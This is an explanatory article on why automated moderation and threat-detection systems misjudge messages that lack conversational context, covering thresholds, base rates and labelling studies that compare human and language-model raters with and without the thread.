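# AI recommendations that go wrong for lack of context

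## How missing context leads to a wrong recommendation

Online platforms, chatbot companies and police forces use automated systems to sort messages, images and reports that are too numerous for people to review one by one. For each item, such as a post, chat, camera frame or alert, the system recommends leaving it alone, removing it, flagging it or referring it to someone. The system can make a false alarm (false positive) by flagging a harmless item, or a miss (false negative) by dismissing or failing to flag a harmful item or real threat. Missing context is one of many causes of both errors. Context means facts outside the item that change its meaning, such as the conversation it belongs to, the speaker, the place, the time and the purpose.

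Suppose someone types "Tomorrow I'm going to kill every one of them" into a chat. If a friend has just asked how the writer managed to lose to the same four players again, the line is a joke about a video game. If the writer pasted it from a play and goes on to ask what it reveals about the character, it is part of a homework question. If the writer has spent two weeks complaining about four classmates by name, and yesterday asked what time the school opens, it may well be a threat. The words are the same in all three cases, but the narrative differs, meaning the connected account of who did what, when and why, whether that account is fiction, a conversation or a file of reports. IBTimes UK's *Snapchat AI Sent a Private Chat to the FBI* recounts a real case in which a student teacher's private joke on Snapchat ended in her arrest.

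### From item to action

The message goes through a system in stages, and context can be lost at nearly every one. First, someone decides whether the item to be scored is a single line, the last twenty lines, or everything the account has ever written. A model then gives the item a score, usually an estimate of how likely it is to be harmful. The organisation compares the score with a threshold, the score or written criterion above which it acts. That comparison produces a recommendation, followed by an action such as deleting the post or suspending the account. A person sometimes reviews the case before or after the action.

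Scoring a post and acting on the score are separate steps, and separating them helps in tracing mistakes. Meta (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate enforcement system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. A model might correctly estimate that the invented message has a 3% chance of being a threat, and the organisation might still choose the wrong action.

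Maria Lungu and Steven L. Johnson of the University of Virginia, writing in Salon in 2026, compare the threshold to a control knob. Turning it down makes the system catch more real threats but also raise more false alarms, and turning it up reduces both. They note that vendors and agencies often set the threshold out of public view, although it affects when police action begins.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the stages more fully, for ChatGPT. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching (a comparison of files against fingerprints of known material) flag conversations of concern. Trained staff then assess each flagged case together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss it, escalate it or ban the account. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI refers the case to the police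 or another authority. OpenAI says it involves people because automated systems may pick up signals without fully capturing intent. The document is the company's own account of its procedure and gives no error rates.

Under a deferral rule, the system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. This helps only if the person gets something the model lacked, and often they don't. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), an interview study, reports that standard review tools may leave out relevant information, and that moderators who take extra time over a hard case can hurt the metrics their employers judge them by. A reviewer in that position has only the text the model had, plus the model's score. That makes it harder to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite other evidence.

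### What the missing fact can be

The most obvious context is the rest of the conversation, and the relevant part can be long. OpenAI notes that a single message may seem harmless while a pattern across one long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. Nearby lines can also mislead. In *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026) point out that several conversations may run through one channel at the same time, so the line directly above a message may belong to a different exchange. They studied 100 hard-to-read Discord messages, most of them full of slang and abbreviations, that other researchers had found by searching for terms related to cybercrime.

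Facts about the speaker include age, role, past behaviour and, most importantly, relationship to the listener. One interviewee in *Content Moderation Futures* said that banter between friends can be hard to tell from real harm. An insult that two old friends trade every morning is a different act when it comes from a stranger, but the difference doesn't show in the text.

Language and place go together, since a word can mean one thing in the dictionary and another in a particular town or chat group. In the message "How much djs left?", from the set that Okatsu and colleagues assembled, the letters stand for David Jones, an Australian department store. A language model took them for a misspelling or abbreviation to do with discounts. Of the 100 messages, 92 contained terms whose relevant meaning was absent from WordNet, a lexical database, and 73 contained terms whose meaning was absent from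 Wiktionary. (The researchers picked the messages for their difficulty, so these shares are no guide to ordinary chat.)

Time matters partly because meanings change. The interviewee who spoke of banter in *Content Moderation Futures* also complained that coded language can evolve faster than people detect it. Time also matters because a claim that is true of one day can be false of another. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) describes a generated image of a protest that may be harmless with accurate information attached but becomes harmful once a fabricated caption assigns it to a different event or location. A classifier that scores only the image cannot detect this change.

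The missing context can also be a text's genre and purpose, as in the homework case. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used word lists to search users' chatbot messages for abuse such as threats, insults and profanity. Pasted books, fiction and code also matched the lists. A guard for long messages removed 24.9% of the threat flags that the lists would otherwise have raised, reducing them from 0.031% of user messages to 0.023%. That is a large share for one rule, though the removed flags are not confirmed errors.

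### Three ways to lose the fact

The fact that would settle the meaning can be unsupplied, unused or unrecorded, and the remedies have little in common.

A fact is unsupplied when the organisation has it but hasn't given it to the system. For example, the chat service stores the friend's question about the four players but gives the model only the reply to score.

A fact is unused when it was in the input and made no difference, or too little. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether models can separate using harmful words from mentioning them, as when somebody repeats a hateful claim in order to rebut it. The wording of the rebuttals showed which was which. GPT-4 nevertheless took mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. The mistake carried over into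 moderation: GPT-4 labelled 15.8% of the rebuttals harmful where it had misjudged the quotation, against 4.5% where it had judged the quotation correctly. Those rates belong to a model from 2023 and have mostly historical interest now. More telling is that prompts explaining the distinction cut the errors, which is what one would expect if the necessary fact had been there all along. (Strictly, wording inside a message isn't context, but the failure works the same way with an earlier message that the model has in its input.)

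A filter that ignores context can also miss hateful messages. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sent hateful messages through AutoMod, the automated filter of the streaming site Twitch. On some datasets, up to 94% got past it. When the researchers added slurs to these messages, AutoMod removed every one. The filter relied on particular words and gave little weight to the rest of the sentence, which expressed the hatred.

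Some context is never recorded, so it is in none of the organisation's files. One of the Discord messages read "Lemme google rw". The annotators working with Okatsu and colleagues had the full channel history, web searches, online dictionaries and a language model, but they never worked out what "rw" meant. Intentions often go unrecorded too. OpenAI told a Canadian minister that it had banned the account of the Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect in June 2025 without a referral, "based on what we could see at that time". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) also reported this sequence.

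The test for sorting these cases is whether the same system would have decided correctly if someone had given it the relevant fact. If the fact was unsupplied, the system would have, and the organisation could have provided the fact. If the fact was unrecorded, the system might also have decided correctly, but nobody at the organisation had the fact to give. If the fact was unused, the system already had it and still went wrong, so the remedy is a better model or clearer instructions.

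The test needs two restrictions. The fact must have existed when the system made its recommendation, so an attack the following month doesn't count. The fact also can't simply state the answer, since telling a system "this one is a threat" would fix any error. The test also needs a standard for "rightly". Studies use a reference label, the human judgement against which researchers score the system's answer, but the people who wrote the label may have lacked context themselves. Okatsu and colleagues acknowledge that their reference readings may not always recover what the writers meant.

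Misrecognising an input is a different failure from lacking context. In October 2025 a surveillance system in Baltimore mistook the crisp packet in a 17-year-old's pocket for a gun, and officers drew their weapons and handcuffed him, according to the Salon article. The system could have got this right by recognising the crisp packet, without any facts about the boy's evening or his football practice. Meta gives a textual example with two nearly identical images of a headline, one false and the other made accurate by changing two words. Again, the image contains everything needed for the right answer.

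Some cases involve both misrecognition and missing context. Salon also describes a Tennessee woman who spent five months in jail after facial recognition software wrongly connected her to fraud in North Dakota. She had never visited North Dakota, and that context could have exposed the error even if the software were no better at recognizing faces.

### Why a better classifier can't tell identical messages apart

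When a classifier's input lacks a fact needed to tell two kinds of message apart, improving the classifier can't eliminate its errors. Suppose a system receives 1,000 messages that are identical in everything it takes as input, and that 970 are jokes and 30 are threats (the numbers are invented). A fixed rule treats them all the same way, so it either flags them all and raises 970 false alarms or ignores them all and misses 30 threats. Flagging at random gives results between these two. For example, flagging a random tenth of the messages produces, on average, 97 false alarms and 27 missed threats.

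Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, put the point in general form while studying why children's school results are so hard to forecast. Cases with the same recorded features get the same prediction, and the best single prediction (by squared error) is the average outcome of the group. The expected error then splits into two parts:

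$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big] + E\big[(\hat f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2\big]$$

For the messages, X is what the system receives, Y is the truth (1 for a threat, 0 for a joke) and f̂(X) is the score. Lundberg and colleagues call the variance term irreducible error, the spread of true outcomes among cases that look the same. The remaining term is learning error, the gap between the score and the true average for those cases. More training data or a better algorithm can reduce only the learning error. In the invented example, a perfect model gives every message a score of 0.03. Its learning error is zero, but an irreducible error of 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291 remains. Reducing that error requires changing what the system receives.

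The children's data suggest that such errors can be hard to eliminate. Hundreds of researchers tried to predict outcomes at age fifteen from 12,942 survey variables collected from birth to age nine. The best score for school grades was 0.19, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect prediction. Later interviews found causes that no survey at age nine could have contained. One boy's grades collapsed in the single term when he attended online school from the basement, where he often played video games. The reasoning applies to moderation, but the 0.19 figure doesn't, because it reflects both irreducible error and learning error, and because forecasting six years ahead is a different task from reading a message.

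Now suppose the classifier also receives the preceding line of each conversation. In this example, whose numbers are again invented, 900 of the messages follow talk about a game and include 2 threats, while the other 100 follow something else and include 28. Flagging only those 100 gives 72 false alarms and 2 misses, with no improvement to the classifier itself.

Real messages are rarely identical, and a system that also receives the account's history will confuse far fewer of them. This supports the argument, because the system uses the added facts to tell the messages apart. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) claims that the company's newer systems understand more context, including regional code words and the slang of niche subcultures. If the claim is true, those systems will make better use of the facts in their input, and some facts about language will no longer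 need to be supplied because the model learned them in training. But even a better model can't take a friend's question into account if the question isn't in its input.

### When flagging is worth it

With the input fixed, the choice between 970 false alarms and 30 misses comes down to costs. Flagging all the messages is worth it only if a miss costs more than 970/30, or about 32, false alarms. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, set out the general rule. Write p for the probability that an item is harmful. Flag the item when

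p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.

Rearranging the rule gives a threshold for p, which is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. An organisation that considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms should flag anything above roughly 1%, including the invented message at 3%. One that considers a miss as bad as ten false alarms has a threshold of about 9% and should not flag the same message. The two organisations can therefore use the same model, agree on the probability and still make opposite recommendations.

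Under this rule, it can be right to act against an item that is probably harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. The right threshold depends on what the flag triggers. A false alarm does little harm if a reviewer spends a minute on the conversation, but it does great harm if armed officers are sent to a school, so the threshold for sending officers should be far higher. The simple version of the rule assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, so an organisation that applies one threshold to both actions is misusing the rule.

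### When nearly everything is harmless

The base rate is the share of all items, flagged or not, that are truly harmful. Three threats in every hundred messages is a high base rate. It is much lower in a second example, where 100 of 1,000,000 messages are threats and the system catches 95% of the threats and flags 1% of the harmless messages. All these figures are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
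|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All messages | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 95/10,094, or about 0.9%. The system raises about 105 false alarms for each threat it catches.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson considered a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is 99% accurate. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, a result that Axelsson admitted surprised him too. He then imagined a computer site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. If a detector caught every break-in and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000, about 2% would be real.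 Axelsson thought a security officer would soon learn to ignore such alarms, though he had not measured this. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still raised around one false alarm per 100 harmless events, with rare exceptions at one per 1,000.

Catching all 100 threats would raise the invented system's precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of its flags to be real while it still caught 95 threats, it would have to flag fewer than one in 10,000 harmless messages, instead of the current one in 100. More context could reduce the false alarms. If seeing the surrounding conversation let the system clear nine in ten of them without clearing any real threats, about 1,000 would remain and precision would rise to about 9%. That is a large gain, but more than nine in ten flags would still point at someone harmless.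 The low base rate isn't itself a form of missing context, but it means there are so many harmless messages that even a small error rate produces many false alarms, whether the errors come from missing context or something else.

Accuracy, the share of all items that a system gets right, hides the problem. The invented system classifies about 99% of the million messages correctly, but a system that flagged nothing would score about 99.99%. For rare events, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision together with recall, which is the share of real threats that the system catches (95% in the example). It also warns that both can mislead when a test set holds a larger share of threats than real life does. On a test set of 500 threats and 500 harmless messages, the invented system would flag 475 threats and 5 harmless messages, a precision of 99%, compared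 with 0.9% on the million messages.

A model's scores need correcting for the actual base rate of threats before anyone compares them with a threshold. Elkan proved how to convert a probability from one base rate to another, assuming nothing else about the threats or the harmless messages has changed. If one message in 10,000 is a threat, a score of 0.95 from a model trained on equal numbers of threats and harmless messages corresponds to a probability of about 0.2%.

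## Experiments that show a message with and without its conversation

Researchers can measure how much a label depends on the conversation by collecting two labels for each message, one from people who read it alone and one from people who also read what came before it. If the labels differ, the message alone may not have been enough to judge it. When a model does the labelling, the comparison shows whether it uses the earlier messages well. Most of these experiments concern abuse or toxicity, an overlapping category that usually means rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion. They deal with insults far more than with threats of violence, so the exact rates may not apply to threat monitoring.

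### Two early studies with opposite results

When *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) reviewed the field, very few researchers had studied detecting toxic language in context. Two studies from that time are still useful because they mainly report human judgements, which don't go out of date the way a model's scores do.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, took 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. One group of paid online workers judged each comment alone. A separate group also saw the title of the discussion and the comment being replied to. The two groups disagreed on 13 comments, about 5%. Nine were judged toxic only with the context and four only without it, so the share judged toxic rose from 4.4% to 6.4% when context was shown. *Toxicity Detection* gives "Great argument!"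 as an example of a comment that is hard to judge alone. It was a reply to an editor who had just called somebody "inherently stupid".

Some of the 13 changes may have nothing to do with context. Three people judged each comment with its context and three others judged it without, so a borderline comment could change label just because different people judged it. A larger sample showed a difference in the same direction. Workers labelled 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic when they read them alone, and 1.5% of another 10,000 when they had the context. Because the two sets contained different comments, the comparison can't show which labels changed.

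*Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) reports the opposite result on Twitter. Workers labelled 8,018 tweets with the preceding tweets in view. About three months later, when they were unlikely to remember their answers, workers from the same pool labelled the tweets alone. They called 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive without the thread and 800 (10%) with it.

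Swearing accounts for much of the difference. In one tweet, the writer announces, with an expletive, that they are hanging up. Read alone, the tweet looks like the end of a furious phone call. In its thread, it continues another user's joke about how to open a call to a person who had ignored their email. The association between swear words and abusive labels, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match), was 0.77 for tweets shown alone and 0.39 for tweets shown in their threads.

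Menini and colleagues also observe that the longer the thread, the fewer tweets the workers called abusive. Their counts, converted here to percentages, support a weaker version of this claim.

| Earlier tweets in the thread | Tweets | Abusive when read alone | Abusive when read with the thread | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,493 | 20.0% | 11.6% | 42% |
| 2 to 5 | 3,355 | 18.1% | 9.7% | 47% |
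| 6 or more | 1,170 | 14.1% | 6.2% | 56% |

Labelers marked tweets from long threads as abusive less often even when they couldn't see the thread, so those tweets were probably milder to begin with. Context still made more of a difference in long threads than in short ones, but the gap is smaller than the "with the thread" column alone suggests.

### Why the directions can differ

Menini and colleagues point out that the Wikipedia study was small and showed workers only the parent comment and the title, whereas their own workers could read every earlier tweet that was still online. A whole thread can reveal that two people are friends, which one earlier comment may not. Pavlopoulos and colleagues had tried showing more of the discussion, but their workers then tended to ignore the context altogether. To keep workers' attention on the context, they asked whether the parent comment was more,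 less or equally toxic. That question could have made workers look for hostility, though they didn't test this.

The amount of thread can't be the whole explanation, because showing only the parent has also lowered toxicity labels. Other researchers relabelled about 10,000 replies to news comments with the parent visible, and their raters called 1.2% of the replies toxic, against 7.2% for the original raters, who had seen each comment alone. (The two sets of raters were different people, so context may not explain the entire fall.)

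Sampling also affects the results. Twitter threads include a lot of banter between friends, while Wikipedia editors are often strangers arguing over a text. When Menini and colleagues tried to retrieve the threads for an existing collection of tweets, they could recover only about 38% of the tweets labelled abusive, compared with 55% of the rest, partly because of deletions and suspended accounts. The missing tweets may have included some that looked worse in context.

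A simpler reason is that workers called only 11 of the 250 Wikipedia comments toxic when they read them alone. Context could therefore make 239 comments look worse but could clear only 11. It made 9 of the 239 look worse, under 4%, and cleared 4 of the 11, over a third. On Twitter it cleared at least 672 of 1,472 messages, or 46%. The two studies are closer than their overall results suggest, since in both of them a large share of the messages that looked bad alone looked acceptable in context. Four out of eleven is a tiny sample, and new raters would have cleared some of those comments even without context. But a moderation system acts on the messages that look bad, and the overall figure of 5% greatly understates how often context changes the judgment of them.

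### Models that flag the word "you"

Researchers and platforms now use language models for much of their toxicity labelling. Google's Perspective, the automated scorer behind most earlier measurements of online toxicity, closes at the end of 2026, and language models are the likely replacement. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested seven of them, mainly on 1.25 million comments posted under news articles. For reference, they labelled a comment toxic if at least half of its crowd raters did. By that standard, 7.6% of the comments were toxic. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% when given the same question as the raters.

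The extra flags were concentrated among comments that addressed somebody. Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no second-person word ("you", "your", "yourself" and so on) and 51% of those that contained four or more. A single human rater, judged against the majority of the other raters, flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Longer comments are more likely to contain second-person words, but the pattern held among comments of similar length.

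This made it look, misleadingly, as if conversations grew more toxic as they went on. People address each other more as an exchange continues. Among the non-toxic comments, 23% of those that opened a thread contained a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down, so Haiku's false alarms were concentrated deep in the threads. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points according to the human labels. When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, the gap between the two trends disappeared.

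### Changing only the pronouns

Comments that say "you" may also contain more questions or disagreement, so that comparison doesn't prove that the word itself triggers the flag. Yue and Vance therefore took a sample of about 60,000 comments and used a fixed rule to put the 24,116 that contained a second-person word into the third person. Haiku labelled both versions. It called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but harmless with "they" in place of "you". Across the sample, Haiku's trend exceeded the human trend by 1.23 points per level before the edit and 0.40 after it. Among comments from the same thread, the edit removed the excess. The reverse edit, turning "they" into "you" in harmless replies two or more levels down, raised the share that Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

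The edit can change more than a pronoun. "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" insults the reader directly, while the same sentence about "them" is a remark about someone else. None of the raters called it toxic, but it would be reasonable to agree with Haiku here. The study's main reply to this objection is that false alarms also climbed, from 8.3% to 42.9%, among comments in which no rater had marked anything wrong. That doesn't settle the matter, because raters can overlook insults like the one about paint chips. A better answer comes from a version of the experiment in which another model paraphrased the comments while keeping their tone and politeness. Haiku then flagged 26.7% of the harmless deep replies that kept "you" and 18.1% of those in the third person.

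The word "you" explains much of why Haiku's false alarms clustered in replies, but most of them remained after the rewriting removed it. Haiku flagged 18.8% of the sample's non-toxic comments before the edit and 15.8% after it. It also found slightly fewer of the toxic comments, 60.7% instead of 65.0%. Toxic comments made up 7.5% of the sample, so these rates imply that precision rose only from about 22% to 24%.

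### Adding the parent comment made the trend worse

Giving Haiku the comment being answered, to help it recognize that "you" is simply how people reply, made its distortion worse. Among replies, the excess in its trend grew from 1.29 points per level without the parent comment to 1.59 with it. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, another Anthropic model, the excess barely changed. Qwen, a small open model that had hardly distorted the trend before, began to distort it.

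The pronoun was no longer the main cause either. Yue and Vance rewrote both the reply and its parent in the third person, which removed only 25% of Haiku's excess among replies where either comment addressed someone. Where both comments did, Haiku flagged 36% of the harmless first-level replies and 50% of those five or more levels down. After the rewriting, it still flagged 30% and 41%. It seems to treat a long back-and-forth as a sign of hostility, whatever the two people are saying.

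The parent comment could also make a toxic reply harder to detect. Without the parent, Haiku caught 68% of the toxic replies to toxic comments and 65% of the toxic replies to civil ones. With it, Haiku caught 69% and 73%, so the context helped mainly with replies to civil comments. Qwen caught 17% and 27% with the parent. A model may rate an insult as milder when it directly follows another. Human raters, by contrast, found a stronger link between a toxic comment and a toxic reply when they could see the parent.

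The model was given the parent but used it badly. Better instructions don't always help. Gligorić and colleagues reduced GPT-4's errors with prompts that explained the difference between using and mentioning a phrase. In this experiment, telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased the false trend by 0.26 points per level, and letting the model reason at length before answering increased it by 0.83.

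### How far the reference labels can be trusted

These results are limited because the raters of the news comments saw each comment alone. They would probably have labelled a sarcastic "Great argument!" as harmless. If a model was given the parent comment and correctly recognised the sarcasm, its answer would then count as a false alarm.

Other researchers relabelled some of the replies with the parent visible. Their raters found far less toxicity than the original raters did, and it fell slightly with depth in the thread, by 0.13 points per level. When Haiku was given the same parents, the toxicity it flagged rose by 1.92 points per level. If Haiku were flagging hostility that the original raters had missed, the new raters should have found more toxicity than the original ones, particularly deep in the threads. The comparison covers only 9,903 replies, but it makes the whole trend hard to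 explain by sarcasm that the original raters couldn't detect.

Yue and Vance also tested other collections. In the Contextual Abuse Dataset, a set of Reddit comments that people labelled with the thread in front of them, Haiku flagged non-abusive comments 5.4 points more often if they contained a second-person word, compared with 16.9 points for the news comments. The difference was between 2.9 and 7.8 points on the Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia collections when Haiku answered each collection's own question. In dialogues between people and chatbots, a second-person word made no difference, although turns with three or more of them drew more flags than turns with none. The size of the bias depends heavily on the setting and the question, so the 51% figure shouldn't be applied to language models in general. The flags are also labels from an experiment, not decisions by a platform to remove anything.

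### Why agreement scores can hide the bias

People usually check a model by comparing its labels with human labels on a few hundred messages and reporting how often they agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is a single number for all the messages, so it doesn't show where the errors are.

In a hypothetical example from Yue and Vance, 10% of comments are toxic at every level of a thread, from the opening comment to the sixth reply. A model finds 80% of the toxic comments at every level. It also flags 5% of the harmless comments at the top of the thread, and this rate rises by one percentage point with each level. The model's kappa is 0.58, which many researchers would accept for a task this subjective. Yet its labels show toxicity rising by 0.9 percentage points per level, although the true rate stays at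 10%.

Their general formula separates the sources of such an error. Write L(Z) for the trend in the human labels and L(Y) for the trend in the model's labels. Then

$$L(Y)-L(Z)=(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}-1)\,L(Z)+S_{FP}+S_{TP}$$

where TPR is the share of toxic comments that the model flags and FPR is the share of harmless comments that it flags. The term with L(Z) covers errors that are equally likely everywhere. As long as the model flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones, such errors shrink a real trend but can't create or reverse one. S_FP is the trend added by false alarms that are commoner in some parts of a thread than in others, and S_TP is the equivalent for correct flags. In the example L(Z) and S_TP are both zero, so the whole false rise comes from S_FP. For Haiku, S_FP supplied 90% of the distortion.

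Very high agreement doesn't rule this out. On the news comments, a model with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged the right number of comments could still produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65, depending on which few comments it misclassified.

Haiku's actual agreement with the raters was poor, at about 0.25, compared with 0.43 for a single human rater. A routine check would have shown that it was less reliable than one person, but not that it was so much harder on replies. Picking the model with the best score would not have helped either. When all seven models flagged about as many comments as the raters did, Sonnet had the highest kappa, 0.33, and the largest distortion. Gemma, an open model from Google with a kappa of 0.26, had no measurable distortion.

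Checking agreement separately at each level of the thread would have revealed the problem. Yue and Vance also built Threadsafe, a procedure that sends human raters the comments that matter most for the trend and are hardest to predict. In simulations, about a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. Checking groups of messages separately is also useful for a moderation team that never studies trends, because a system with an acceptable average can still flag half the messages in a harmless group.

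### What models gain from training on conversations

Haiku received no special training for the task. A classifier trained on messages paired with their context might learn how to use that context. Researchers usually score such classifiers with F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

Early on, Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of feeding the parent comment to a classifier but found no evidence of improvement. They suspected that too few comments depended on context for the classifiers to learn from. This scarcity also limits the possible gain, because if context changes 5% of the labels, even perfect use of it can correct only about one message in twenty. In response, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos relabelled an existing collection with context and trained a classifier to predict which posts need it (*Context-Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Classification*,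 2021).

A recent study has found little more. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, collected 7,388 replies in English and Danish, each paired with the text it answered. Annotators labelled the replies for hateful content, for constructive content such as defending a victim or reasoning with an attacker, and for agreement with the text they answered. The researchers then trained two versions of each of four models, one that received only the reply and one that received both texts.

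| Model | F1 for finding hateful replies: alone → with parent | F1 for agreement: alone → with parent | Average F1: alone → with parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.813 → 0.816 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.65 → 0.67 | 0.71 → 0.72 | 0.816 → 0.820 |
| Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa-base | 0.58 → 0.53 | 0.69 → 0.67 | 0.806 → 0.786 |
| mmBERT-base | 0.55 → 0.37 | 0.66 → 0.68 | 0.790 → 0.793 |

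Dencker and colleagues call the improvements marginal and inconsistent, which is fair. Three averages rose by less than half a point and one fell by 2.0 points. Gains that small could easily be chance, since the study used a single split of the data, with 80% for training and 20% for validation. Three of the four models also got worse at finding hateful replies when they received the parent, one of them dramatically, which the averages don't show. Agreement was the label most likely to benefit, because it has no meaning without the parent, and it improved in three models, but only by a point or two.

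Nouri, Cointet and Clavel (2025), in *Graphically Speaking*, had more success with the Contextual Abuse Dataset. They argue that earlier classifiers received the wrong kind of context, either a single earlier comment or a whole discussion run together as one text, which obscures who was answering whom. They instead represented each discussion as a network linking each comment to its replies. To keep the network small, they included roughly what a Reddit user would see when writing the comment: the original post, its five most popular replies, the top answer to each of those, and the chain of replies leading to the comment being classified. The model processes each comment's text and then passes information along the links, one step per layer, learning how much weight to give each neighbouring comment.

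The model did best with three layers, reaching an F1 of 0.7624 while typically drawing on only five comments and never more than twelve. Nouri and colleagues report that it significantly outperformed models with no context and models that received the conversation as flat text. One comment in the data reads, in full, "No u". It counts as abusive because it belongs to a chain of retorts that began with a homophobic insult, which no classifier could work out from the comment alone.

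The choice of data probably helped as much as the network did. The annotators had read the preceding thread, and they marked context as critical in a third of the abusive cases. A model that uses the thread well therefore has many more errors to correct in this collection than it would among random Wikipedia comments. The result shows that structured context can help where meaning often depends on it, but not that the same model would do better on ordinary traffic, most of which is harmless with or without its thread.

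### Whether toxicity is in the text at all

These classifiers treat the conversation as extra evidence for a label that the message already has. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) argue in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* that words have no toxicity of their own, and that toxicity belongs to the event of a particular audience reading them in a particular setting. In their view, giving a classifier the parent comment may improve its predictions, but the classifier is still trying to detect the wrong thing.

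On their definition, a message is toxic for a reader when the reader perceives it as breaking the relevant norms and this perception causes stress. Both parts are necessary. They write an event as e = (x, C, a), where x is the message, C the context and a the reader or group of readers, and score its toxicity as

$$\tau(e)=g\big(\nu(e),\,\sigma(e)\big)$$

Here ν is the perceived violation and σ the stress, each between 0 and 1. The function g can take several forms, but it must give zero whenever ν or σ is zero. If g multiplies them, a message that a reader finds very improper (0.8) but hardly upsetting (0.1) scores 0.08. For a larger audience, the score is a weighted average over readers, and the weights can be higher for the people the message targets.

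The definition has some odd consequences, which Berezin and colleagues accept. An obscene insult in Chinese has low toxicity if the recipient can't read Chinese, however hostile the sender was. A flirtatious joke meant as a compliment can have high toxicity if it distresses the recipient. More intuitively, the definition counts an insult that two old friends trade every morning as harmless because it upsets neither of them.

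Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, start from nearly the opposite position. They built vocabularies of terms that they consider derogatory in themselves, with 3,904 entries in English alone. They count "sissy" as derogatory even when one friend tells another "don't be such a sissy" and neither minds, because the word reinforces a stereotype about gay people. Their system does use some context, since a language model decides which sense of a word applies. They also accept that a group can reclaim a slur, but say that tone, phrasing and target within the text are often enough to tell a reclaimed slur from a hostile one. They give this as a reason for working without information about the speaker, but they didn't test it.

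Berezin and colleagues ran no experiment either, so the labelling studies are the best evidence available. These studies give the text-based view some support, because about 95% of the Wikipedia comments kept their label when workers saw the context. But most of those comments were plainly harmless, and the text is enough to recognise such comments. Text alone is much less reliable for the messages that a filter is likely to flag. Among the tweets that looked abusive on their own, nearly half or more lost that label once workers read the thread.

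This still doesn't prove that toxicity belongs to the event. A worker who changes a label after reading the thread may be correcting a mistake about what the message meant all along, which fits the extra-evidence view equally well. None of these studies measured how the recipients felt. Perhaps more telling, annotators still disagree when they have context. In the Contextual Abuse Dataset, their agreement was 0.583 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa, even though they could read the full preceding thread. If toxicity depends partly on who is reading, some disagreement should remain however much of the conversation people see, but vague guidelines would also produce disagreement. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the message and thread the same while changing the audience, which is close to one of the tests that Berezin and colleagues propose.

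Two of their recommendations make sense on either view. Whoever creates a reference label should state whose reading it represents. And when information about the speaker, the audience or earlier exchanges is missing, a system should report uncertainty or defer to a person instead of treating the gap as evidence that a message is harmless. But collecting that information can mean inferring people's relationships and emotional states from private data, and Berezin and colleagues warn that their framework could serve as an excuse for surveillance.

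The reception-based definition suits insults better than threats. Someone who describes a planned attack in a private chat may upset nobody, because the only reader is a machine or a sympathetic friend. The message then scores low, yet it may be the most dangerous one in the system. Whether it is a real threat depends on what the writer intends to do, not on whether anyone is offended. The extra-evidence view is right here, because the earlier conversation is evidence of that intention.

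## Tests of whether models can follow a long story or an incomplete file

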